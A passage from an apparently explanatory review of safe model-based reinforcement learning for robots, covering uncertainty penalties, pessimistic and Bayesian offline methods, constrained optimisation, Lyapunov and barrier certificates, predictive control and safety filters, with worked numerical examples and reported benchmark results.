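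RWM-U also predicts a variance for the randomness of the robot itself, but its training makes this variance useless. The loss is the squared error of a random draw from the prediction. If the prediction has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average loss for a recorded outcome y is (μ − y)² + σ². This is lowest at σ = 0, however random the robot is.

*Robotic World Model* (2025) reports that policies often exploited small model errors during online learning, causing more than 20 failures on average. These failures occurred in a simulator that stood in for the real robot, and the paper cites the risk of damage as one reason for not training on the robot itself.

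When a physical robot fails, the cause can be hard to establish. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, studies of real systems often lack the records needed to tell a model error from a badly specified objective, a delay or a control fault. To trace a failure, an operator needs the observations, the state estimates, the predictions for the actions the controller rejected, the action it selected, and the action the robot carried out.

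## Making the learner cautious where the model is uncertain

Policy optimisation exploits a learned model's errors most easily where training data are scarce. Several methods therefore reduce what the policy can gain in those regions by lowering the reward, ending the simulated task, assuming the worst plausible dynamics or cutting the rollout short. Researchers developed most of these methods for offline learning, where the controller cannot try an action to find out whether its value was overestimated.

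### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model error for a state and action, and λ is the penalty weight. The method adapts MBPO to offline learning. It trains the ensemble once, on the fixed recordings, and generates short rollouts as MBPO does. It then subtracts λu from every predicted reward before using that reward to train the critic and the policy.

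The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states, for every state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong prediction can inflate the estimated value by at most γu/(1−γ). Setting λ = γ/(1−γ) makes the penalty λu equal to this bound, so a policy's real return is at least its penalised return in the model.

Yu and colleagues also compare the learned policy with any other policy π:

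real return of learned policy ≥ real return of π − 2λε_u(π)

ε_u(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's score by λε_u(π), and the model may already have undervalued π by the same amount. If π is the policy that collected the data, the model should be accurate along its rollouts, so the learned policy should do at least about as well.

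In the theory, the penalty weight λ is very large, at 99 when γ = 0.99. If u is 0.0001 at every step, the learned policy can fall short of π by at most 1.98, where the largest possible value is 100. If u is 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 per step, which cancels almost any reward, and the bound on the shortfall rises to 198, which is too large to guarantee anything. Designers therefore choose a smaller λ by experiment and give up the guarantee.

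In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes such methods as typically basing the penalty on ensemble disagreement instead. The choice matters in a noisy system, because a penalty based on predicted standard deviation still penalizes the policy for noise that the model predicts correctly.

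The researchers compared the two on tasks that differ from the recorded ones. A simulated cheetah had been recorded running, and the new task was to jump while running. A four-legged robot had been recorded running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The table shows average returns.

| Penalty | Cheetah, jumping | Four-legged robot, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | −981 | 19 |
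| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Actual model error | 3,819 | not tested |
| *Best recorded run* | *1,809* | *2,312* |

Without a penalty, the cheetah's return varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. On one set of recordings of the cheetah's ordinary running task, the penalty did not change the average return. The penalty matters most when the task takes the policy away from the data, but its benefit is limited even then. The four-legged robot also learned to run at 45 degrees, but not at 60 or 90.

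*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to real robots. It bases the penalty on epistemic uncertainty and trains the policy with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

### How the weight changes the decision

Suppose a known route pays 1.0. The model predicts that another route pays 1.5, with an uncertainty of 0.4.

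| Weight λ | Known route | Uncertain route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | uncertain |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | uncertain |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | tie |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | known |

The right weight depends on how reliable the uncertainty estimate is. If the model never overestimates the reward by more than 0.4, the uncertain route yields at least 1.1, so a weight of 2, which rejects that route, gives up at least 0.1. But if the true error can be twice the estimate, the uncertain route may yield only 0.7, so a weight of 1, which accepts it, risks losing 0.3.

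Only the product λu affects the decision. If a retrained ensemble gives an uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.4, a weight of 2 has the effect that a weight of 1 had before, and the controller switches to the uncertain route. A designer who retrains the model must recheck the weight. Dividing u by its average over the recorded data, as Ni and colleagues do, makes weights easier to compare between data sets.

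### Ending the task in unknown territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, drew a hard boundary instead:

1. Learn a dynamics model from the recordings.
2. Classify each pair of state and action as known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise.
3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the system never leaves and which costs κ per step.
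4. Find the best policy in the changed model.

With rewards between −1 and 1, κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −100, the lowest possible. Sending a policy to HALT when it reaches an unknown state-action pair therefore cannot make the model overestimate the policy's value. The model can still be slightly wrong about known pairs, so a policy's value in the changed model can exceed its real value by up to 2γα/(1−γ)², or 1.98 for α = 0.0001. This bound assumes that the designer knows the distribution of starting states.

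The price of this caution is that the best policy may need an unknown pair. Let T be the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action on the real system. If the search in step 4 is perfect, the learned policy's loss compared with the best one is at most

4γα/(1−γ)² + 2/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

With α = 0.0001, the first term is 4.0. The second term is 1.3 if T is always 500, but 73 if T is always 100, out of a possible range of 200. More data can shrink both terms, but only if the data cover the states that the best policy visits.

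Nobody can measure the model's true error for every state-action pair, so the practical version uses an ensemble of networks. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it treats a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

HALT's hard boundary also blocks any good route that crosses a small gap in the data, whereas MOPO's penalty lets the policy cross if the reward on the other side is high enough. Kidambi and colleagues still reported the best results on 12 of 20 benchmark configurations, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

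Some methods end the task at an uncertain transition and give no further reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model whose final state gives zero reward. The policy then learns to avoid uncertain transitions if rewards are never negative, but to seek them out if every step has a negative reward, just as a robot penalized at every step can increase its total reward by falling early.

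The original theory for both MOPO and MOReL assumes the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward. When the reward is learned, the uncertainty estimate has to cover errors in the predicted reward as well as the predicted next state.

### Preparing for the worst plausible model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set M of models that are all consistent with the data. The controller solves

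max over π of { min over m in M of J(π, m) }

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m. If M contains the real system, the worst-case return cannot exceed the real return, because the real system is one of the candidates for the minimum.

This caution can worsen performance, as the scalar system x′ = 2x + bu shows. Suppose the designer knows only that b is constant and lies between 0.6 and 1. The controller designed for b = 1 does not stabilize the system if b is 0.6. Among controllers of the form u = −kx, k = 2.5 has the lowest worst-case cost, 9.67x². That is within 1% of the optimum if b is 0.6, but more than twice the optimum of 4.24x² if b is 1.

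With neural networks, nobody can search the whole set of models. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) instead trains the model as an opponent of the policy:

1. Fit a model to the recordings.
2. Adjust the model to lower the current policy's estimated value, while keeping its predictions close to the recorded transitions.
3. Generate rollouts with the adjusted model and use them to update the critic and the policy.
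4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The recorded data constrain the model only in the regions they cover. Elsewhere the model can predict bad outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid those regions without a separate penalty. The guarantee for the exact worst-case model does not necessarily hold in practice, because gradient training may not find that model.

An uncertainty penalty can be seen as a milder form of the same idea. Suppose an opponent may change the dynamics, but pays α for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. Ni and colleagues show that, when α is large, the opponent lowers the expected value of the next state to approximately

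E[V(s′)] − Var[V(s′)]/(2α)

If the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25. With α = 25, the cautious value is 4.5. A smaller α lowers the opponent's penalty for making changes and makes the controller more cautious.

### Stopping rollouts where uncertainty is high

MACURA, a 2024 method, limits where the model generates data and leaves the reward unchanged. According to Ni and colleagues, it sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of the uncertainties of the first predictions in the current batch of rollouts. A rollout stops when its uncertainty exceeds this threshold or after ten steps, whichever comes first.

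Infoprop followed in 2025 and raised the limit to about 50 steps. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, give its condition for trusting a single prediction as

H(Ŝ′) ≤ λ₁

where H is the entropy, a measure of spread, that remains in the predicted next state because of epistemic uncertainty. Infoprop also adds up the uncertainty along the rollout. If every step adds 0.1, a limit of 0.2 per step never stops the rollout, but a limit of 1 on the total stops it after ten steps. The running total helps when many small errors accumulate.

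Stopping a rollout keeps inaccurate transitions out of the training data. It does not provide a lower bound on the real return, because the critic can still overestimate the value of the last state, as in the edge-of-reach problem. MOReL avoids this by giving the end of the rollout the worst possible value. MACURA and Infoprop learn online, so new data can correct the critic.

### Averaging over plausible models

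Ni and colleagues question whether explicit caution is needed at all. Their method, NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"), maximises the average return over the plausible models:

max over π of E[J(π, m)]

The average weights each model m by its probability given the data. It is never below the worst case, so the objective is less pessimistic than that of a robust Markov decision process. The policy also uses the history of the run so far, so it can adapt as that history reveals which model fits the real system.

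A choice between two slot machines illustrates the advantage of a Bayesian controller over one that penalizes uncertainty. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5, and all the recorded plays are on A. Nothing is known about machine B, so the ensemble's uncertainty about it is about ten times larger. With a large enough penalty, the penalized controller plays A for all 100 rounds. The Bayesian controller tries B and keeps whichever machine seems better.

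Suppose the Bayesian controller needs ten plays of B to tell how often it pays. If B pays with probability 0.9, the Bayesian controller earns 90 on average and the cautious one earns 50. If B pays with probability 0.1, the Bayesian controller earns 46, only 4 less than the cautious one.

The scalar system allows a direct comparison of worst-case and average-case control. Suppose b is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6. The system has no noise, so the controller can calculate b after one step.

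| Controller | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for b = 1 (u = −1.62x) | 4.24x² | infinite | infinite |
| Lowest worst-case cost (u = −2.5x) | 9.67x² | 9.67x² | 9.67x² |
| Lowest average cost (u = −2.22x) | 6.23x² | 10.70x² | 8.47x² |
| Lowest average cost, adapting after the first step | 5.28x² | 10.84x² | 8.06x² |

Averaging lowers the cost considerably if the motor is strong and raises it somewhat if the motor is weak. It still stabilises both systems, but only because instability has an infinite cost here. If rewards are bounded, higher rewards in some plausible models can outweigh a failure in another.

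NEUBAY applies the idea to simulated robots:

1. Train an ensemble of 100 networks on the recordings.
2. Draw a recorded state together with its history, and pick one network for the whole rollout.
3. Run the policy in that network until the task ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found on any recorded input.
4. Train the critic and the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined data, with no penalty.

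MOPO typically uses rollouts of one to five steps. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts were longer than a value that ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Without a penalty, the method needs this length to dilute the critic's overestimates. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold, the rollouts became shorter and the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion data sets collapsed:

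| Share of recorded inputs below the threshold | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

Long rollouts also required adding layer normalisation to the networks. It rescales their internal features to a fixed size, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. This keeps predictions from exploding, though they can still be wrong. In the researchers' test, predictions without layer normalisation exploded after about ten steps.

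Long rollouts can also work with pessimism. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL supports rollouts of up to 500 steps, because HALT removes the critic's estimate from uncertain regions. ADM-v2, another 2026 method, combines a penalty with full-episode rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when the penalty was weak. The case for short rollouts is therefore strongest for methods that penalise uncertainty lightly and never stop a bad rollout.

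### Where caution still wins

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets and compared it with published results for other methods. It had the best average score on 7 of them, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Averaged over each group of tasks, the best cautious model-based method did better:

| Tasks | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
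| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, object manipulation | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The best cautious method differs from group to group, so the table does not show that any single one beats NEUBAY in every group. MOPO and RAMBO, which averaged 70.3 and 68.9 on D4RL locomotion, are no longer the strongest cautious methods.

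The kind of data explains much of the difference. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets from poor policies, 5 of 7 from better policies that covered a moderate range of situations, and only 3 of 15 from better policies that covered a narrow range. Staying close to the recorded behavior is a good strategy when a competent policy produced it, and an ensemble trained on narrow data learns little about anything else.

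The researchers also added a penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. On D4RL locomotion, penalty weights of 0.04 and 0.2 barely changed the average score of 80.1. A weight of 1 lowered it to 73.1, and a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely by task. On one hopper data set, a suitable weight raised the score from 54 to 106. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, even a weight of 0.04 cut the average from 43 to 5.

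### Choosing the weight without the real system

These scores depend on tuning that a designer often cannot do. Ni and colleagues adjusted two settings for each data set by running the trained policies in the true environment and reporting the best result. They describe this as common practice, and the cautious methods they compare against were tuned the same way. Tuning this way on a physical robot would mean running insufficiently cautious policies to see which ones fail. Such failures can include collisions, as with Li and colleagues' walking policies for ANYmal D when the penalty was too small.

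Held-out recordings offer a partial substitute. A designer can compare u with the model's actual errors on these recordings and raise the weight λ until λu is at least as large as nearly all of the errors. In the route example, if held-out errors reach twice the estimated uncertainty, a weight of 1 is too low. This check works only for situations like the recorded ones, and the weight matters most in other situations. Ni and colleagues leave choosing settings offline to future work.

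### Why a high average return does not settle safety

A policy with a high average return can still fail in rare cases. Suppose policy A earns 90 in all of 100 plausible models, while policy B earns 100 in 95 of them and crashes in the other 5, earning nothing. A Bayesian controller chooses B because its average is higher, at 95, while a robust controller chooses A. If the 100 models represent the uncertainty correctly, B has a 5% chance of crashing.

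Benchmark scores have the same weakness. On recordings of a walking robot controlled by a partly trained policy, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0, while a cautious method called MoMo averaged 95.0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Someone who has to run a single trained policy may reasonably prefer MoMo despite its lower average. The scores don't measure how often the robot fell.

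Adapting during a run also depends on the controller surviving its first attempts. A bad play on a slot machine loses only one round, but a vehicle that tests its brakes at an unfamiliar speed may crash before it can try again. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

An uncertainty penalty on the reward discourages the controller from taking unfamiliar routes, whether or not they are dangerous, so it does not ensure safety by itself. If a well-recorded route ends in a crash once in a hundred runs, the uncertainty estimate u is close to zero there, and no penalty weight will keep the controller away. Only the reward itself or a separate safety cost can do that. The penalty may also make the controller avoid a harmless route because it has no data about it.

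Eisele and colleagues aim the caution at failure more directly. They train one component of their controller with a reward of 1 for each step on which the state is safe and the model is certain. Leaving this region ends the rollout with a reward of −1/(1−γ), or −100 for γ = 0.99. The resulting value Q gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps before the system leaves the region:

E[T] ≥ log( (1 − (1−γ)Q)/2 ) / log γ

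A value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 90 means at least 298. These bounds hold on the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate in the region classed as certain.

### The uncertainty estimate behind every method

All these methods need an uncertainty estimate that rises where the model is wrong. When all the networks in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer, a penalty based on disagreement is zero for any λ, MOReL classifies the transition as known, and no disagreement threshold stops the rollout. Averaging over 100 models, as NEUBAY does, does not remove an error they all share. RAMBO does not use disagreement, but its guarantee likewise fails if the set of plausible models excludes the real system.

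An uncertainty estimate with the wrong scale does less harm than one that misses errors entirely. For the released ANYmal model RWM-U, disagreement ranked rollout errors well but severely understated their size. A percentile threshold like MACURA's depends only on the ranking, and a larger λ can compensate if the estimate is off by a constant factor. But the formal guarantees of MOPO and MOReL also require the right scale.

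Where the ensemble's members agree on a wrong prediction, the designer has to add the missing uncertainty. The delivery vehicle in the invented collision had been recorded only below 3 m/s, and its model predicted the same strong braking above that speed. A designer who knows that tyres can slip could include every braking rate from 2 to 5 m/s² above 3 m/s in the set of plausible models. A worst-case planner driving at 4 m/s would then start braking at least 2.65 metres from the wall instead of 1.8, and the vehicle would stop in time.

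## Enforcing constraints when the model may be wrong

An uncertainty penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour, but not familiar behaviour that the model predicts will be dangerous. To enforce a safety limit, the controller needs an explicit constraint. The weakest constraints restrict only the average number of violations, while the strongest keep the system within its limits at every step, provided that the designer has a valid bound on the model's error.

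### Learned safety costs

A second critic can estimate the discounted total of future safety costs, V_c, in the same way that the first estimates reward. The controller trains both on rollouts and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

maximise V(s) − λ(V_c(s) − d)

Here d is the limit on safety costs, and λ is the penalty weight on them. After each policy update, the algorithm raises λ if V_c is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if V_c is below d. The designer therefore chooses d instead of setting λ directly.

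Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 100 with a safety cost of 0.3, a slow policy earns 80 with no safety cost, and the safety budget is 0.1. The two policies score the same when λ is about 67. The best solution uses the fast policy in a third of runs and the slow one in the rest, which gives an average reward of 86.7 and an average safety cost of 0.1. This meets the constraint, but the runs that use the fast policy are as dangerous as they would be without it.

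LAMBDA, by As and colleagues, allows for model error by sampling several plausible world models and computing an upper bound on the safety cost from them (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022, *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*). If five models predict safety costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, the average of 0.076 meets a budget of 0.1, but the highest prediction does not. LAMBDA also uses an upper bound for the reward, which encourages exploration. SafeDreamer adds a safety-cost critic and a multiplier to Dreamer's latent rollouts.

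The multiplier does not protect against a danger the model does not predict. If rollouts contain no violations, V_c stays under the budget and λ falls to zero. A designer can reduce this risk by updating λ with safety costs measured on the real system, but that requires real violations.

Methods with an average budget can also be unsafe while they learn. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained a simulated car to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. Over 100,000 steps, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a model-free method with such a budget, had more violations than plain SAC, where a violation ended the run. CPO was still learning at that point, and its reward eventually caught up.

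### A penalty that outweighs any reward

If the penalty for a violation is large enough, no reward can make up for it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large the penalty must be. They replace every unsafe state with one that the system never leaves, where it receives a penalty of C at each step.

Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and an action that makes a violation unavoidable within ten steps. At best, the action earns 1 per step for ten steps and then pays C for ever:

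(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 − C × 0.99¹⁰/0.01 = 9.56 − 90.44C

A safe action leads to a state from which the controller can avoid violations for ever, so its value is at least 0, the total for the lowest possible reward. The safe action is certain to win if 9.56 − 90.44C is below 0, which requires C > 0.106. A penalty of 0.11 per step for ever is therefore enough. In general, for a violation at most H steps away,

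C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before the violation. It is 1.73 per step for a violation 100 steps away and 151 per step for one 500 steps away.

The theorem requires a fixed H such that failure occurs within H steps from every state where it is unavoidable, but some systems have no such H. In the scalar system x′ = 2x + u, with control limited to 1 and failure at a deviation of 10, failure is unavoidable from every state above 1. It comes after ten steps from 1.01 and after seventeen from 1.0001, and the number of steps grows without limit as the starting state approaches 1. With H = 10, the guarantee does not cover a thin band of states just above 1.

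The theorem also assumes a deterministic system. Suppose a risky action earns 1 per step forever but has a 1% chance of leading to a violation ten steps later, while a safe action earns 0.5 per step. With C = 0.11, the risky action is worth 99 and the safe one 50. The safe action is worth more only if C exceeds 54. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random systems but do not test it.

When the model is learned, it predicts a set of possible next states, and the method uses the lowest value in that set. If the set always contains the real next state, the resulting value is never above the true one. The controller then chooses a safe action wherever some action's worst-case value is at least r_min/(1−γ). Far from the data, the set has to be large, and there may be no action that passes this test, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

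Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), adds the penalty to MBPO. It departs from the theorem by averaging over the ensemble, because taking the lowest value made the controller too cautious to explore. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, with ten-step rollouts and five training runs each, after removing the reward for staying upright so that the reward did not already contain the safety goal. They report reward similar to or higher than that of four model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. SMBPO did not eliminate violations, and raising C reduced them further but slowed learning.

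### Turning a value function into a certificate

A penalty influences what the controller learns, but someone still has to check whether it learned the right behavior. A certificate has properties that an engineer or a program can check directly.

Without discounting, an exact value function V falls at every step by that step's cost, so it is a Lyapunov function if every state except the target has a positive cost. If V falls everywhere in the level set V ≤ c except at the target, a system that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target. To enforce a limit as well, the designer chooses c small enough for the whole set to lie within the limit. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses value functions as candidate Lyapunov functions because they fall in this way, although its printed inequality points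 the wrong way and leaves out the discount.

A trained critic satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately. In the scalar example with V = 4.24x² and u = −1.62x, one step from x = 0.1 lowers the true value from 0.042 to 0.006, a drop of 0.036. If the critic is 0.02 too low at the first state and 0.02 too high at the second, its estimate rises. Near the target the true drop goes to zero, so even a tiny error can make the estimate rise. Discounting can remove the true drop, and a value function that is exact for the model may still rise on the real system. A critic is therefore only a candidate certificate until it passes a check that allows for model error.

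Berkenkamp and colleagues run this check with a Gaussian process:

1. Lay a grid over the states.
2. At each grid point, take the model's confidence band for the next state and compute the highest value that V could have there.
3. Accept the point if this is lower than the present V by a margin that covers the states between grid points.
4. Find the largest c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes.

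If the confidence bands contain the true dynamics everywhere with probability 1 − δ, the level set is safe with at least that probability.

In the scalar example, suppose the data show only that b is between 0.7 and 1. In the worst case, b = 0.7, the next state is 0.87x and V falls by about a quarter, so the controller passes the check for every plausible b. If b could be as low as 0.6, the next state could be 1.03x and V could rise by 6%, so the controller would fail. The check therefore detects the worn motor that the model-based value function did not account for, as long as the confidence band is wide enough to include the motor's true b.

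The check takes a lot of computation because the margin for the gaps between grid points forces the grid to be fine. The margin depends on how sharply V, the dynamics and the policy can change. For b between 0.7 and 1, a state near x = 1 needs a grid point within 0.02, and a state near x = 0.1 needs one within 0.0002. No grid is fine enough at the target, so the method has to start from a policy already known to be stable in a small region around the target. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as in value iteration. At a hundred values per variable, even a pendulum, which has only two variables, needs 10,000 points.

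The main experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy based on it was stable only in a small region. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true stable region.

For this experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the very wide theoretical confidence band with two standard deviations. This gives roughly 95% confidence at each state separately, instead of high confidence at all states at once. On a grid of 10,000 points, the band could miss the truth at 500. The pendulum's perfect record is evidence that the narrower band worked in this experiment, but the theorem does not cover that band.

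### Barrier functions and reachable sets

A Lyapunov function proves that the system approaches a target. A barrier function proves only that it stays in a set, which leaves more freedom to do the task. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The controller may use any action for which

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

where η, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. With η = 0.7, h can fall from 1 to 0.3, then to 0.09, and never below zero.

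The condition protects the system only if some available action always satisfies it. In the scalar system with control limited to 1, h = 1 − |x| works. At x = 0.9, the next state may be at most 0.97, and any available control of −0.83 or lower achieves that. A designer who knew only the failure limit might choose h = 10 − |x|. At x = 4, this function allows zero control, which lets the state double to 8. At x = 8, the condition requires a control of −6.6, which the motor cannot deliver. The designer therefore has to know a set of states in which the available controls can keep the system forever, and a wrong model can lead the designer to overestimate that set.

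Reachability analysis computes the set instead. Let g(s) be the amount by which a state exceeds a limit, so that it is negative inside the limit. A reachability function R estimates the largest g that the policy will meet in the future:

R(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ max{ g(s), R(s′) }

The recursion has the form of a Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the sum, so a critic can learn R. A state counts as safe if R is at most zero, and the designer does not have to set a budget.

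The discount makes the recursion converge, but it can cause a state to be classed as safe when a violation is inevitable but distant. Suppose g is −1 on every step until a violation, where g = 1, and γ is 0.99. Then k steps before the violation, R is 2 × 0.99ᵏ − 1, which is negative for any k of 69 or more. At fifty steps a second, the certificate therefore classes a state as safe when an inevitable violation is about 1.4 seconds or more away. Raising γ allows the certificate to detect the violation earlier.

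Yu and colleagues' method, Distributional Reachability Policy Optimization (DRPO), also accounts for model uncertainty. It learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for R, and accepts an action only if μ + kσ is at most zero. If μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.2, the action passes at k = 1 (84% confidence) but fails at k = 2 (97.7%). DRPO trains a second policy, the shield, only to minimize μ + kσ. During training, the shield takes over whenever the main policy proposes an unsafe action. During evaluation, the controller instead searches between the two policies' actions for a safe one close to the main policy's.

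On a cartpole, a quadrotor and two navigation tasks, with five training runs each, DRPO had the fewest training violations of the eight methods tested, including SMBPO, and earned comparable reward. Its final policies very rarely broke the limits, but Yu and colleagues used k = 1 for the navigation tasks, which allows a fairly high chance of error even if the learned distribution is right. They also note that a Gaussian may be a coarse approximation. Since nobody checked the learned function over the whole state space, it can serve as a warning signal but does not prove safety.

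### Predictive control with tightened limits

A planner can test its constraints only on predicted states. If the real state can differ from the prediction by up to e, the planner can keep the real state within a limit of 10 by holding the prediction within 10 − e. But e usually grows over the course of the plan, which makes this harder.

Suppose the scalar model's one-step prediction is wrong by at most 0.1. Because the system doubles every deviation, the bound on the error grows to 0.3 after two steps, 0.7 after three and 12.7 after seven. A seven-step plan would have no permitted states left. Control engineers avoid this by including corrections in the plan. If the controller adds −1.62 times the gap between real and planned state to its planned control, each gap shrinks to 0.38 of its size before the next error arrives. The accumulated gap then never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.16, however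 long the plan.

The corrections use up some of the available control. A gap of 0.16 needs a correction of 0.26, so if the motor can deliver up to 1, the plan may use only 0.74. The planned state can then stay within 0.74 forever, and the real state within 0.74 + 0.16 = 0.90. This is the same boundary as for random disturbances of up to 0.1.

The plan also needs a safe ending, because a plan can respect every limit and finish in a state from which failure is unavoidable. The controller therefore works as follows:

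1. Find a plan that keeps the predicted states within the tightened limits and ends in a region where a backup policy is known to keep the system safe. In the example, this region runs from −0.74 to 0.74.
2. Execute the first action with its correction.
3. Look for a new plan at the next step.
4. If there is none, or if the optimiser runs out of time, continue with the old plan and then switch to the backup policy.

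Because the old plan remains valid, the controller always has a safe option. This would have helped in the experiment by Jordana and colleagues, where a robot arm violated its distance limits because the optimiser sometimes ran out of time.

The guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within the assumed bound. If the real error can be 0.15 instead of 0.1, a system at 0.9 under full control can move to 0.95, then 1.05 and 1.25, and nothing can bring it back. Koller and colleagues took the bound from a Gaussian process, so the limits hold with high probability. Oh and colleagues list the drawbacks of such methods: they usually need a rough model and a safe starting region with a backup controller, their guarantees are probabilistic, and Gaussian processes scale badly.

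### Safety filters and the cost of using them

A safety filter can enforce a certificate with any controller by passing safe actions unchanged and replacing the others. Many researchers expected this to reduce performance, either because the filter blocks useful actions or because the system jerks back and forth when the policy keeps outputting unsafe ones.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter can avoid this loss of performance. A perfect filter never lets the system leave the viability kernel and never changes an action that would keep the system inside. An algorithm that trains with this filter cannot violate the constraints. Because every safe action is still available, the best policy under the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that training starts inside the kernel, the system does not change over time, and rewards are bounded. The filter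 must also stay in place after training, because the policy has never experienced the results of its unsafe proposals and may still make them.

With a wrong model, the filter loses either safety or the guarantee of best performance. In the scalar system, whose kernel ends at 1, overestimating b makes the filter allow unrecoverable states. If the model instead puts b at 0.8, the filter allows only states up to 0.8. The system is then safe, but the controller cannot collect any reward in states between 0.8 and 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees the best performance. A designer who is unsure of the model has to underestimate b.

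Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on the simulated car, with five training runs per task. They trained a reachability function and a backup policy in the simulator because exact methods for computing the kernel handle about six state variables, and the car has more than 40 observations. One filter used only the learned function and had fewer violations than CPO and SAC, but still had some. The other had no violations. It simulated each proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car stopped without a collision.

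The car earned at least as much reward with either filter as without one. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle close to the walls, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because it prevented crashes from which the car would have learned little. The perfect record depends on an accurate simulation and a known safe state. For the car, that state is standing still, but a drone in mid-air has no such state.

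### Error margins from recent mistakes

When the designer has no reliable bound on model error, the controller can estimate one from its own record. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, do this for a barrier function. After each step, they compare the predicted value of h(x′) − (1 − η)h(x) with the real one and store the size of the error. The filter then picks the action closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies

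h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) + S

where S is a margin taken from the stored errors by a method called conformal prediction. For a 2% failure rate and 99 stored errors, S is the 98th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to hold any rank among the hundred, the chance that it exceeds S is at most 2%. The method makes no assumption about the model, but it needs at least 49 errors before it can give a finite margin at this level.

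The assumption about ranks fails when the robot enters a new situation, because new errors tend to be larger than old ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the target failure rate as the robot runs. With a step size δ, each miss lowers the target by 0.98δ, which widens the margin, and each success raises the target by 0.02δ. Forty-nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 2%, although the margin widens only after a miss has happened.

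The filter was tested on a simulated cartpole and quadrotor whose initial models had the wrong masses. The quadrotor also flew in wind that its model left out. The table shows the share of 100 experiments that had no constraint violations during training.

| Filter | Cartpole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier function without margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier function with conformal margin | 100% | 98% |

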